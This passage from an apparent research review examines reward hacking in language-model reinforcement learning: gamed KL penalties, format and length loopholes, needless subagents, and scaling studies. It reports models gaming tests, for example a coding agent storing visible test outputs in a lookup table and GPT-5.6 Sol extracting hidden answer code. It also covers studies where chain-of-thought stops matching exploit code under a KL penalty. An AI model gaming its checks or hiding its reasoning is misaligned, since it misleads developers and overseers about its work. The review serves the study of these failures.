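Most of these failures are mathematical mistakes rather than cases of a policy finding an easy way to satisfy the penalty. But sampling can also make the estimated penalty too small, and training for reward can lead a policy to benefit from this. The earlier policy uses method B instead of A once in a million answers, while the reference model uses B in 10% of answers. If we treat the choice of method as a single token, the true divergence is 0.105 nats. In a batch of 1,000 answers, the policy will almost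 certainly use A every time. K1 then gives the correct 0.105, but K3 gives 0.005, about a twentieth of the true value, because the batch is missing the rare answer that uses B, for which K3 is about 100,000. K3 has low variance only when the two models are fairly close.

The accurate estimate doesn't help method B reduce the KL divergence either. With K1 in the reward, every answer in the batch receives the same penalty, so subtracting the group's mean removes the penalty from the update.

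## Reports from training libraries and model developers

Underestimating the KL divergence weakens the penalty, and a negative estimate turns the penalty into a bonus. Hugging Face warned developers about this in 2024 in the *Training FAQ* of its guide to TRL, the widely used open-source library it maintains for training language models with reinforcement learning.

### When the penalty becomes a bonus

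TRL computed the total reward as the task reward minus β times the measured KL. With β at 0.05, a measured KL of −10 nats would add 0.5 to the reward. Hugging Face warned that exploiting this bug can be much easier for a model than learning to earn the task reward.

A true KL divergence can't be negative. For a single token a, Jensen's inequality gives

$$
\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}\right]\ \ge\ -\ln\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi(a)}\right]=-\ln\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)=0
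$$

A single token can still have a negative log-ratio if the policy gives it less probability than the reference model does. The average log-ratio must be zero or more only if the tokens are sampled from the policy's own distribution. Generation software often alters that distribution before sampling. If the trainer then compares the unaltered probabilities, the average can be negative.

A minimum length is one such alteration. The software blocks the end token until the response is long enough. Suppose the reference model gives the end token a probability of 0.001 before then, while the policy gives it 0.9 and scales all the other tokens by about 0.1. The other tokens keep their relative probabilities, so the policy writes just what the reference model would write under the same block. But each token it writes has a log-ratio of about −2.3. Over twenty tokens, the measured KL is −46 nats,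 and at β = 0.05 the policy gains 2.3 in reward for unchanged text, more than twice the reward for a correct answer when the task reward is 0 or 1. The divergence computed over the whole vocabulary is 5.9 nats per step, or 118 over the twenty, so an accurate penalty would have subtracted 5.9 from the reward.

The FAQ's sentence on minimum length appears to have the direction backwards. It describes a policy that gives the end token a very low probability and all the others very high ones, but such a policy gives the tokens it writes higher probabilities than the reference model does, so their log-ratios are positive. If the reference model gives the end token a probability of 0.2 and the policy gives it almost none, each written token adds 0.22 nats to the measured KL. In a Hugging Face forum thread titled *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation*, a user quoted a version of the guide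 with the opposite wording, which agrees with the derivation.

The FAQ's other example is top-k sampling, where the software picks only from the k most probable tokens. Suppose those tokens have 99% of the probability under the reference model but only 50% under the policy, in the same proportions. Each sampled token then has a log-ratio of −0.68. An entropy bonus over the full vocabulary would rise, because the policy's other 50% is on tokens that the software never picks. The policy would therefore gain from both the KL penalty and the entropy bonus while generating the same text.

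The version quoted on the forum adds a third case. Trainers add padding tokens to the shorter responses in a batch to match the length of the longest. If the trainer doesn't exclude the padding from the KL estimate, the policy can gain by making padding less probable than the reference model does. Short responses would gain the most, because they have the most padding.

It is less clear that training would produce these policies, and Hugging Face describes no run in which it did. In the minimum-length example, an update raises or lowers the probability of the tokens the policy wrote, and the probability of the blocked end token moves the other way. Most trainers first subtract an average reward, so these movements roughly cancel and nothing steadily raises the end token's probability. A trainer that puts the plain log-ratio, K1, in the loss would steadily raise it, because K1 makes every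 written token less likely and the end token is never among them.

An automatic controller would reduce the bonus, but it would also reduce the penalty for any real drift. In the original controller that Lambert describes, β shrinks by 2% at each update when the KL is far below the target, so a KL that stayed negative would halve β about every 34 updates.

### Recommended settings

Hugging Face recommended sampling from the model's full distribution, with no minimum length and no top-k or top-p limit (top-p keeps only the most probable tokens up to a set total probability). It said these settings usually caused no problems, and advised developers to keep the measured KL between 0 and 10.

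In Hugging Face's mid-2026 documentation, *PPO Trainer* and *RLOO Trainer* still subtract K1 from the reward by default. *GRPO Trainer* uses K3, which can't fall below zero. RLOO resembles GRPO but compares each response with the average of the others in its group. The last column of the table applies each formula to one token from the minimum-length example.

| TRL trainer | Estimate | Where it enters | Default weight | Measured KL per token |
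|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | K1 | Reward | 0.05 | −2.3 |
| RLOO | K1 | Reward | 0.05 | −2.3 |
| GRPO | K3 | Loss | 0 | 6.7 |

RLOO's default settings sample from the full distribution, so the bug doesn't arise unless a developer changes them. But TRL also lets developers pass other options to the generation software, including a list of tokens to block, and these override the defaults. If every response in an RLOO group then received the same 2.3, subtracting the average of the other responses would remove it, so the bug would affect training only through differences between responses.

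Many developers now speed up training by generating text with a separate engine, which creates a milder mismatch. Rounding and hardware optimisations make this engine's probabilities differ slightly from the trainer's. Hugging Face reports that the difference has destabilised training, so TRL by default reweights the text by the ratio between the two sets of probabilities, within limits.

### Keeping or dropping the KL penalty

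Developers who drop the KL penalty mostly give reasons unrelated to gaming. Mistral removed it from *Magistral* because the policy moved far from the reference model anyway and the benefit didn't justify the compute needed to maintain a copy of that model. Lambert reports that GLM-5's developers removed it to make the model improve faster. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* also lists a penalty weight of zero in its settings for DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO. Hugging Face made zero the default for GRPO after several studies found that the penalty wasn't essential.

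Mistral's first reason describes a KL penalty that visibly failed, since the policy moved far from the reference model despite it. A policy that had found an easy way to satisfy the penalty would have kept its measured KL low. Mistral gives neither the penalty's weight nor the size of the divergence, so the penalty may have been too weak.

Lambert attributes the wider trend to developers needing less protection, because rewards from automatic checkers are much harder to over-optimise than reward models. This fits the results of Ackermann and colleagues, where the penalty helped with learned rewards but not with rule-based ones.

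A policy trained without a KL penalty has no KL term to game, but developers may also lose the measurement. When the penalty's weight is zero, TRL neither loads the reference model nor logs the KL divergence, though developers can still compute it separately. Lambert shows a run of the open model OLMo-2-7B with no penalty, in which the KL rose and then fluctuated while the reward increased, and he considers this healthy.

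Some developers now limit a different divergence, the one between the policy in training and the slightly different version that generated the text. Lambert says that GLM-5 and Kimi both leave a token out of the update when its probabilities under the two versions differ too much. In his own terminal-agent recipe, this divergence caused more trouble than drift from the original model, and the instabilities grew once a task took more than ten turns. Leaving a token out adds nothing to the reward, so this limit can't turn into a bonus as a negative KL estimate can.

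DeepSeek appears to have kept the KL penalty but changed how it is estimated. *Paper Index*, a list of TRL settings for reproducing published methods, includes a bias-corrected KL estimate that probably comes from DeepSeek-V3.2, a successor to R1. The standard correction multiplies each token's K3 estimate by ρ, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older policy that generated it. This accounts for the text having come from an older policy. Because ρ depends on the current policy's parameters, it also restores the part of the KL gradient that standard GRPO leaves out.

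### Format, length and language rewards

DeepSeek-AI added its format reward to the accuracy reward, whereas Mistral made the correct format a condition for earning any reward. In *Magistral*, a response with the wrong format earns 0, and the trainer doesn't check its answer. The right format earns 0.1, and a correct answer earns another 0.9. The response must contain exactly one pair of reasoning tags, which rules out the repeated closing marker that Gan and colleagues found in AutoThink. The format check doesn't depend on the text between the tags.

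Mistral's length penalty, which follows DAPO's design, applies only near the maximum length and never exceeds 0.1. Hugging Face's settings for DAPO have a maximum of 20,480 tokens and start the penalty 4,096 tokens earlier, so a response of 16,000 tokens is not penalized. The penalty discourages responses that the limit would cut off, and hiding reasoning from the token count avoids no penalty unless the response is close to that limit.

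Both developers also rewarded responses for staying in one language, but they measured this differently. DeepSeek-AI used the proportion of words in the target language when it trained R1. If 50 words out of 500 are in another language, the proportion is 90%, and adding 500 words of filler in the target language raises it to 95%. Mistral removed formulas and code, then used a classifier to identify the language of the problem, the reasoning and the answer. If all three matched, the response earned 0.1. Filler doesn't increase the reward for a response that already passes. However, a few words in another language probably don't change the classifier's result, and words inside a code block don't count.

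Neither developer reports that a policy exploited these gaps. Mistral says its model followed the user's language with little mixing and kept its performance on reasoning tasks, while R1's performance dropped slightly. The small weight of Mistral's language reward may have helped, since a policy gains from earning it only if this lowers its chance of a correct answer by less than about 11 percentage points.

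Mistral also avoids the amplification that GRPO can cause when every response in a group is correct, because it subtracts the group's mean but divides by a standard deviation computed over a larger batch. A 0.1 difference in the language reward therefore stays a ninth as large as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

### Needless subagents

*Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes an auxiliary term that was open to gaming in a far larger model than those in the controlled experiments. Kimi K2.5 is an open model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It can act as an orchestrator that divides a task among subagents working in parallel. Kimi Team trained the orchestrator and kept the subagents fixed.

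An orchestrator can easily settle into doing everything itself, so Kimi Team added a reward for creating subagents. But it can earn this reward by creating many subagents without dividing the task in any meaningful way. Kimi Team call this spurious parallelism and class it as reward hacking. To prevent it, they added another reward for subtasks that the subagents finish:

$$
r_{\mathrm{PARL}}=\lambda_1 r_{\mathrm{parallel}}+\lambda_2 r_{\mathrm{finish}}+r_{\mathrm{perf}}
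$$

Here r_perf is the task reward. An orchestrator can also exploit the finishing reward by assigning trivial subtasks that are always finished.

Kimi Team also limited critical steps, a measure that counts only the slowest subagent in each parallel group. Suppose a task takes one agent 40 steps. If the orchestrator spends one step creating four subagents that each do ten steps of the work, the count is 11. If it instead creates twenty idle subagents that take two steps each and then does the work itself, the count is 43, so needless subagents don't help it stay within the limit. But the limit doesn't discourage them either, because running the twenty idle subagents alongside the four useful ones would leave the count at 11.

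Kimi Team reduced both λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over the course of training. By the end, creating a needless subagent earned no reward, but an orchestrator that had already learned to do so was under little pressure to stop if the extra subagents did no harm.

The finished system improved on measures that neither added reward covers, so at least some of the parallelism was useful. On broad search tasks, the F1 score, which combines accuracy and completeness, was 79.0% with subagents and 72.8% with a single agent, and the work took as little as a quarter of the time with subagents. But Kimi Team don't say how many needless subagents the orchestrator created, or compare training with and without the finishing reward. They also don't make clear whether they saw the problem in their own runs or anticipated it.

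### What developers leave out

Developers' reports can prove that a failure happens in a real training pipeline, but they seldom establish what caused or fixed it. Full-scale training is expensive, so developers rarely repeat a run with one term removed. They also often change several things at once, so if a behaviour disappears after they add a new reward, the reward may not be the reason.

Developers are probably more likely to report problems they fixed than problems they didn't, because fixed problems help to justify the method in a technical report. For example, spurious parallelism helps to justify Kimi Team's second reward.

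Even detailed reports omit important settings. *Paper Index* notes that the paper behind the corrected KL estimate doesn't give its KL weight, so Hugging Face used DeepSeek-R1's value of 0.001. Someone who reproduces the method with that value may apply a much weaker or stronger penalty than the original.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from developers who release their models' weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish long system cards, but they seldom disclose which auxiliary terms they trained with, and almost never disclose the coefficients. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a closed model's short reasoning or tidy format reflects the intended property or a shortcut that satisfies the term. The lack of published cases from these companies is therefore very weak evidence that their models haven't learned such shortcuts.

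## Comparisons across levels of capability

Most studies that compare weaker and stronger models measure gaming of the task reward, so applying their results to auxiliary terms is an extrapolation. A few small experiments apply the same auxiliary term to models of different sizes, and these are the most direct evidence on whether capability matters.

### The same term at several sizes

The most systematic of these experiments concerns the KL penalty. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using the same seven KL weights at each size. They used methods such as DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which train the policy on pairs of existing summaries to make the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one.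 These methods need no separate reward model and no new samples from the policy. The KL weight β works as it does in reinforcement learning.

With the same KL penalty weights, the smallest model reached a much higher KL divergence than the larger models, and its summaries started to get worse almost immediately, as judged by GPT-4. The largest model was less prone to this decline. With one of the three training methods, it kept its divergence low and showed little or no decline.

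This is the opposite of what we would expect from the worry about capable learners. But the small model didn't satisfy the penalty easily, since its measured KL was high. These methods also never sample from the policy during training, so training can't reinforce a low-KL trick that the policy happens to produce, as it reinforced silence in the experiment by Cohen and colleagues.

Rafailov and colleagues also tested how much of each policy's change length could explain. For each new summary, they computed the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's, and measured how well the summary's length predicted it. Length was a much better predictor for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the other two, and at every size it was a better predictor when the KL budget was small. They hypothesize that a policy with little capacity or a small KL budget relies on the simplest features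 of its data. If so, a tight KL penalty could make a policy's changes more superficial. They tried adding a length term only at 2.8 billion parameters, where it didn't prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

In Ackermann and colleagues' AlpacaFarm results, the benefit of a KL penalty also grew with model size, from 4.1 points for the smallest model to 8.6 for the largest. However, the larger models gained more from training in general, and all three models are small by current standards.

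*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) compares the effect of a length penalty on reasoning models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The penalty shortened both models' responses, but it shortened the larger model's much more. The larger model may have been better at removing padding, or it may have left out steps that it didn't need but a reader would, and token counts aren't enough to tell which.

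*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) trains two base models of similar size but different strength under a strict format rule that requires the final answer to be inside a box command. The weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, wrote longer and longer responses, never learned to answer correctly and eventually collapsed. The stronger model, Qwen-2.5-7B, followed the rule at first but did worse later in training. Neither model met the rule without losing task reward. The paper attributes this to the rule penalising many correct answers that were in the wrong format.

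*Ring-Zero* (2026), which scaled reinforcement learning from a base model to a trillion parameters, also reports a format loophole. A rule that required only an opening reasoning tag led to rapidly growing responses while the reward stayed flat. The developers read the raw text and found that the model was exploiting the loose rule. They then adopted a rule that required closing tags and a definite end. They compared two rules, not models of different sizes, so the comparison can't show whether size mattered.

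No published experiment appears to hold an entropy coefficient fixed across several model sizes while measuring the variety of strategies. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) tested constant coefficients on one 7-billion-parameter model. Entropy eventually rose sharply and the model collapsed at four values from 0.0005 to 0.01. Huang, Lu and colleagues used an ordinary entropy bonus at two model sizes, but it made little difference to accuracy at either.

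### Early studies of the task reward

The idea that capability makes gaming worse comes in large part from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They built four simulated environments: road traffic, the response to COVID, insulin doses for a diabetic patient and the Atari game Riverraid. They defined nine flawed rewards, or proxies, across these environments and trained agents on the proxies while measuring the true reward separately. Their main measure of capability was the number of parameters, which they increased by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment.

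As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, typically while the proxy reward rose. In four of those five cases, it fell suddenly because the larger networks behaved differently. In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a highway, and the proxy was average speed instead of average commute time. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp. Suppose merging slows all 20 cars to 22 metres per second, while stopping one car lets the other 19 travel at 25. Stopping that car raises the average speed from 22 to 23.75 metres per second, even though the car never arrives.

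Pan and colleagues checked this with three other measures of capability. Finer control over acceleration lowered the traffic agent's true reward but left its proxy reward about the same. More COVID testing, which gave the agent better information, had a similar but weaker effect. In Riverraid, longer training first raised both rewards and then lowered the true one.

With four proxies, the true reward did not fall as networks grew. One of these proxies rewarded the Riverraid agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Agents with larger networks flew better and passed more checkpoints, which earned points, so both rewards rose. But some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level.

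The type of flaw made a large difference. Four of the nine proxies measured the right things but gave one of them too little weight, much like a badly tuned auxiliary term. Of these four, only the one with too small a penalty for changing lanes lowered true reward. The other five measured the wrong thing, or the right thing in too few places, and four of them lowered true reward. These results give some reason to expect cheap satisfaction to grow with capability, at least for agents like these, because it depends on the second type of flaw.

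Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found no such effect of policy size in language models. They treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the standard of true quality and trained other reward models on its preferences. They then optimised policies against these imperfect copies. If d is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, the true score under reinforcement learning is approximately

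$$
R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d)
$$

where a and b depend on the reward model. The score peaks when ln d = a/b − 1 and returns to its starting value when ln d = a/b. If the formula holds that far, training has used up all its gains once the KL is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak.

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. Both reached their best true score at almost the same KL, so the larger policy did not exploit the reward model sooner. The gap between the reward model's score and the true score was also nearly the same. The larger policy started out better and gained less from training.

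These runs had no KL penalty, so they can't show whether a penalty restrains a larger policy less. In a separate test at 1.2 billion parameters, adding a penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping training early. At any given KL, the policy trained with the penalty had a higher score from the imperfect reward model but the same true score, which is a mild form of the failure that Cohen and colleagues saw. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

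*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also finds that policy size has little effect on reward hacking, with newer and larger models. In its experiments, policies of three sizes, up to 32 billion parameters, were trained to answer medical questions. A weak model graded the answers against a checklist, and a panel of three much stronger models checked the grades. The larger policies earned better scores from the panel. But during training, the panel rejected a growing share of the checklist items that each policy newly got credit for, and this share grew at a comparable rate at every size.

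### Coding agents with hidden tests

Other work from 2026 finds less gaming in stronger models. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could run visible tests that each covered one feature. Hidden tests combined the same features, as a real user would. They measured gaming as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed.

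Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. The average gap was smaller for models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, but no model's average gap was zero. Strong models could still have large gaps. For example, Claude Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, had gaps of 43 to 48 points under three search strategies. Gaps were also larger on longer tasks, and the 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program.

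In the most blatant case, OpenAI's Codex agent was supposed to write a C compiler, but it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure kept the table because its visible score was higher.

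Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but not together. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping rows couldn't handle columns from joining two tables. Zhao and colleagues count this as part of the gap but say the agent was not deliberately gaming the tests.

### Multimodal models from 2 to 32 billion parameters

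Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained four sizes of the same model on questions about images. The model was supposed to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. Each model first learned from example answers, and reinforcement learning followed. A far larger model then judged the results in two ways:

- The hacking rate is the share of responses that the judge classes as gaming, such as a stock refusal of a harmless question.
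- The worse rate is the share of questions on which the judge scores the response below the same model's response from before reinforcement learning.

A response can be worse without being an example of gaming, so the two rates aren't comparable. Yao and colleagues also compared several rewards. The outcome-only reward depended mainly on whether the model refused. The answer-aware reward added credit for using words from a reference answer. A third added an evidence bonus for naming things visible in the image and penalized words that matched neither the image nor the reference answer.

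| Model size | Hacking rate, outcome-only | Hacking rate, answer-aware | Hacking rate, with evidence bonus | Worse rate, answer-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% | 40.0% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% | 35.3% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 41.7% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% | 26.4% |

The answer-aware reward cut the 32-billion-parameter model's hacking rate from 18.3% under the outcome-only reward to 11.9%, and its worse rate from 54.9% to 26.4%. The 11.9% in the table is a hacking rate and the 54.9% is a worse rate, so the difference between them does not measure the benefit of a better reward.

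Larger models had lower hacking rates under every reward, though the rate under the outcome-only reward hardly changed between 8 and 32 billion parameters. Reward design mattered about as much as size. The 4-billion-parameter model with the answer-aware reward had a lower hacking rate than the 32-billion-parameter model with the outcome-only reward.

The evidence bonus is an auxiliary term, although not one of the usual five. It rewards naming objects, to make answers rely on the image. Adding it and its companion penalty raised the hacking rate at all four model sizes, by 2.2 to 3.4 points, with no clear trend across sizes. The test set had 320 questions, so each increase represents only 7 to 11 responses and could be due to chance, but an increase at all four sizes is better evidence of a real effect. On a separate set of chart questions, where a large model judged whether the response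 really used the image, a similar bonus lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%.

Yao and colleagues used one KL weight and one length penalty for all model sizes, so their results can't show whether the larger models satisfied those terms more easily.

### A rise with scale in code

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, found the opposite trend. They trained coding models on programming problems using flawed tests with three known loopholes. One loophole lets a program return an object that counts as equal to whatever the test expects. They counted a solution as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the flawed tests and close to zero on a complete set.

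By the end of training, hacks made up 8% of solutions from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% at 7 billion and 65% at 14 billion. Beigi and colleagues connect this to an ability they call PRIME, which requires a model to tell whether a solution is really correct, predict whether the flawed tests will accept it, and explain the loophole. When they asked the models about known hacks, the models did all three for 10%, 62% and 78% of the hacks, from the smallest model to the largest.

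Beigi and colleagues describe the pattern as a threshold, but a steady rise fits the hack rates equally well. The rate rose by 18 points per doubling between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which is about 2.2 doublings, and by 17 points in the doubling from 7 to 14 billion. The comparison may also mix a base model with an instruction-tuned one. The 7-billion-parameter score matches the one they give for a base model, while their main 14-billion-parameter model was instruction-tuned. Instruction tuning raised the PRIME score in all three model families they tested.

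The 14-billion-parameter model developed the parts of this ability one after another. It could assess correctness by about step 27, predict the flawed tests' results by step 47 and explain loopholes by step 103. Frequent hacking began around step 164. The average score on the complete tests rose to 49% by about step 100, then fell to 12%. When Beigi and colleagues switched a model that was already hacking to the complete tests, its hack rate dropped from 40% to 3%. Frequent hacking returned within 22 steps after they restored the flawed tests.

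*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) also reports a reversal at scale. It studies methods that train a model on labels the model generates itself. These methods reduced reward hacking in 58% of runs with models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, but in no runs at 70 billion, where hacking increased on average. The paper suggests, without testing this, that the training doesn't disrupt larger models' exploits because those models carry them out more coherently.

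### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in several ways at once, and the table sets out the main ones.

| Study | Measure of capability | Trained on the flawed reward? | What counts as gaming | Change with capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Network size | Yes | True reward falls under the proxy | More, for 5 of 9 proxies |
| Gao and colleagues | Policy size | Yes | Gap between imperfect and true score | About the same |
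| *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* | Policy size | Yes | Credit that a stronger panel rejects | About the same |
| Zhao and colleagues | MMLU score | No | Passing visible tests but not hidden ones | Less |
| Yao and colleagues | Model size | Yes | Needless refusals and generic answers | Less |
| Beigi and colleagues | Model size | Yes | Passing flawed tests with a near-zero true score | More |

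Training on the flawed reward can't be the main explanation, since the studies that did so found increases, decreases and no change, but it still affects how to interpret a result. *SpecBench* measures what finished models do when given a flawed test, and their developers may have trained them against gaming. Training and evaluation are also less distinct than they seem, because an agent that keeps its best-scoring attempt is optimising the visible score, and even the untrained model in SocioHack found many of the loopholes.

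The results depend on how researchers measure capability. In Riverraid, when the proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, Pan and colleagues found that true reward did not fall as networks grew but did fall with longer training. In *SpecBench*, models with higher MMLU scores had a smaller gap, while more search steps did not reliably shrink the gap and sometimes widened it. More training or search optimises the flawed proxy further, whereas a better starting model can also do the real task better. Pan and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, so a larger network had more power to optimise the proxy but no prior knowledge of the task. This may be why their results look worse than most results for language models.

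One experiment on an auxiliary term showed both effects: more optimisation produced a shortcut, and less skill at the task made it more common. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a length reward similar to the one Adly and colleagues tried. With enough training, the model began to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself. The repetition was worse when training accuracy was low.

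That result suggests that another cause is whether the model can do what the developers intended. Most failures in *SpecBench* came from programs whose parts didn't work together, a problem stronger models are better at avoiding. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler task. They conclude that better tests help when the agent is already capable of the task but can backfire when the task is too hard. Ability matters in a similar way in the multimodal study. Under its outcome-only reward, refusing a risky question scores 6 points more than answering it, and answering a harmless one scores 3 points more than refusing. A model that understands the image better has less need to guess which kind of question it faces. Before GRPO rescales the rewards, a model that can't tell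 does better to refuse whenever the chance of risk is above one in three.

*Countdown-Code* (2026), a set of experiments on models that can cheat at programming tasks, only partly supports this explanation. Cheating began when the true reward levelled off or dropped, as it would if models turned to cheating once they stopped improving. But the cheating could itself have caused the drops. Models also cheated less on harder problems, even though they were less able to solve those honestly. The paper attributes this to cheating being more difficult on harder problems.

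The model therefore also has to be able to use the shortcut. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, the smallest model rarely learned to explain the loopholes or use them. The 14-billion-parameter model could do both, and since its true score never exceeded 49%, it gained far more from exploiting the tests than from solving the problems. A model that solved nearly every problem would gain little from the same loopholes, so the hack rate might fall again at higher capability. Beigi and colleagues also list training a 32-billion-parameter model, but their discussion of size covers only the three smaller ones. Most known shortcuts for auxiliary terms, such as writing the closing marker first and reasoning afterwards, take much less skill than these loopholes, so a similar rise with capability is more likely for terms that are hard to exploit.

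Even with the same models and reward, the effect of model size can depend on the training algorithm. Yao and colleagues ran a stress test with a reward that gave its highest score to one exact refusal phrase. As model size increased from 2 to 8 billion parameters, the hacking rate fell from 67.2% to 45.5% under DAPO but stayed at 67% to 68% under RLOO.

Differences in how researchers count gaming probably explain much of the remaining disagreement. The measures used by Zhao and colleagues and by Yao and colleagues include a good deal of poor work, such as disconnected features and generic answers, which stronger models produce less often. Beigi and colleagues count only solutions that pass the flawed tests while almost completely failing the real task, which usually requires a working exploit. Two measures can also rank the same models differently. Under the answer-aware reward, the 8-billion-parameter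 model had a lower hacking rate but a higher worse rate than the 4-billion-parameter model.

How evaluators score gaming can also change their estimate of a model's capability. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Counting cheating attempts as failures, METR's usual method, gave 11.3 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The cheating included extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

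## Whether cheap satisfaction becomes harder to see

METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol depend on which attempts METR recognised as cheating. Every count of gaming has this weakness. To find out whether cheap satisfaction gets harder to see, researchers need to define it in a way that doesn't depend on anyone noticing it.

### A measurable definition

Cheap satisfaction is subtle when the metric that developers routinely log for a term stays within the range of a sound run, but an independent measure of the intended property does not. A measure is independent if training doesn't reward it and it can distinguish cases that the term treats the same. For a length penalty, the routine metric is the token count, and an independent measure might test whether the remaining reasoning still helps a reader predict what the model will do.

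Subtlety depends on both the model and the check. Among runs where the independent measure got worse, a check's miss rate is the share it fails to flag. If stronger models are subtler, a fixed check should have a higher miss rate on them.

No one appears to have published miss rates for auxiliary terms, but we can roughly order the known cases by the easiest check that would reveal each one.

| Check | Case | The term's routine metric |
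|---|---|---|
| Curve of the term's own metric | Entropy runaway | Far above the range of a sound run |
| Another training curve | Nine-token responses | Full format reward |
| Reading outputs | Text in other languages under a diversity bonus | High diversity score |
| Splitting a metric by label or region | Long reasoning labelled as non-thinking | Many responses with the cheaper label |
| Comparing the reasoning with the output | Reasoning that doesn't match the behaviour under a KL penalty | Low KL on the reasoning |
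| A separate test of the property | Shorter reasoning that predicts behaviour less well | Lower token count |

### Reasoning that doesn't match the behaviour

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute studied KL penalties in *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness*. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The researchers trained open models on coding problems whose tests had known flaws. The prompt asked the models not to exploit the flaws, but the task reward depended only on passing the tests. The models initially solved fewer than 2% of the problems. They learned to exploit the flaws both with and without a KL penalty.

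The penalty changed the reasoning the models wrote before their code. A language model judged whether the reasoning matched the code, so a response that reasoned about an honest solution and then wrote an exploit counted as a mismatch. With Olmo-3-32B, mismatches were consistently more common under the penalty across three random seeds. With Qwen-2.5-32B, which had only one seed, the mismatch rate was about 70% without the penalty and nearly 100% with it. The penalty had a weight of 0.02 and made up only about 2–3% of the total loss.

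UK AISI then measured the KL divergence separately for the reasoning and the code. The KL on the reasoning was much lower in a run with mismatches between the two than in one where an extra reward had made the reasoning match the code. The run with the lower, apparently healthier KL therefore had less honest reasoning. The researchers had not expected the effect and first noticed it while reading responses by hand.

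The preferred explanation is that the penalty suppresses words describing the exploit. The reference model rarely writes such words, so using them raises the divergence, and they add no reward if the model can produce the exploit without them. When the penalty covered only the final output, the mismatch rate fell by roughly half, which supports this explanation but doesn't account for the remaining mismatches.

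UK AISI also considers other explanations. The starting model may have a strong habit of writing about honest solutions, which could explain Qwen's high rate without the penalty but not Olmo's results. The same few flaws worked on every problem, so the models may have memorised them and not needed to reason. However, Olmo could have memorised them equally well without the penalty, and its reasoning matched its code in that case. The models may also work out the exploit without writing it down, which is hard to distinguish from memorisation.

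The way GRPO usually applies the penalty may contribute too. For reasoning C and output O, the total divergence is

$$
D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(C,O)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(C,O)\big)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(C)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(C)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{C\sim\pi}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(O\mid C)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(O\mid C)\big)\Big]
$$

Suppose the reference model mentions an exploit in one response in 1,000 and uses it in half of those. When its reasoning is ordinary and doesn't mention the exploit, it uses it only once in 10,000 responses. A policy that always mentions the exploit and then uses it has a divergence of 7.6 nats from the reference, compared with 9.2 nats for a policy that reasons as usual and then uses it. An exact KL penalty is therefore lower here for the honest reasoning, which mentions the exploit.

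Standard GRPO puts the KL estimate in the loss, so the gradient omits the effect of earlier tokens on later divergence. The update therefore discourages mentioning the exploit without accounting for how the mention makes the code more likely under the reference model. UK AISI's description suggests that its runs worked this way, but UK AISI did not test an exact gradient. With different numbers, an exact penalty could also favour the mismatch.

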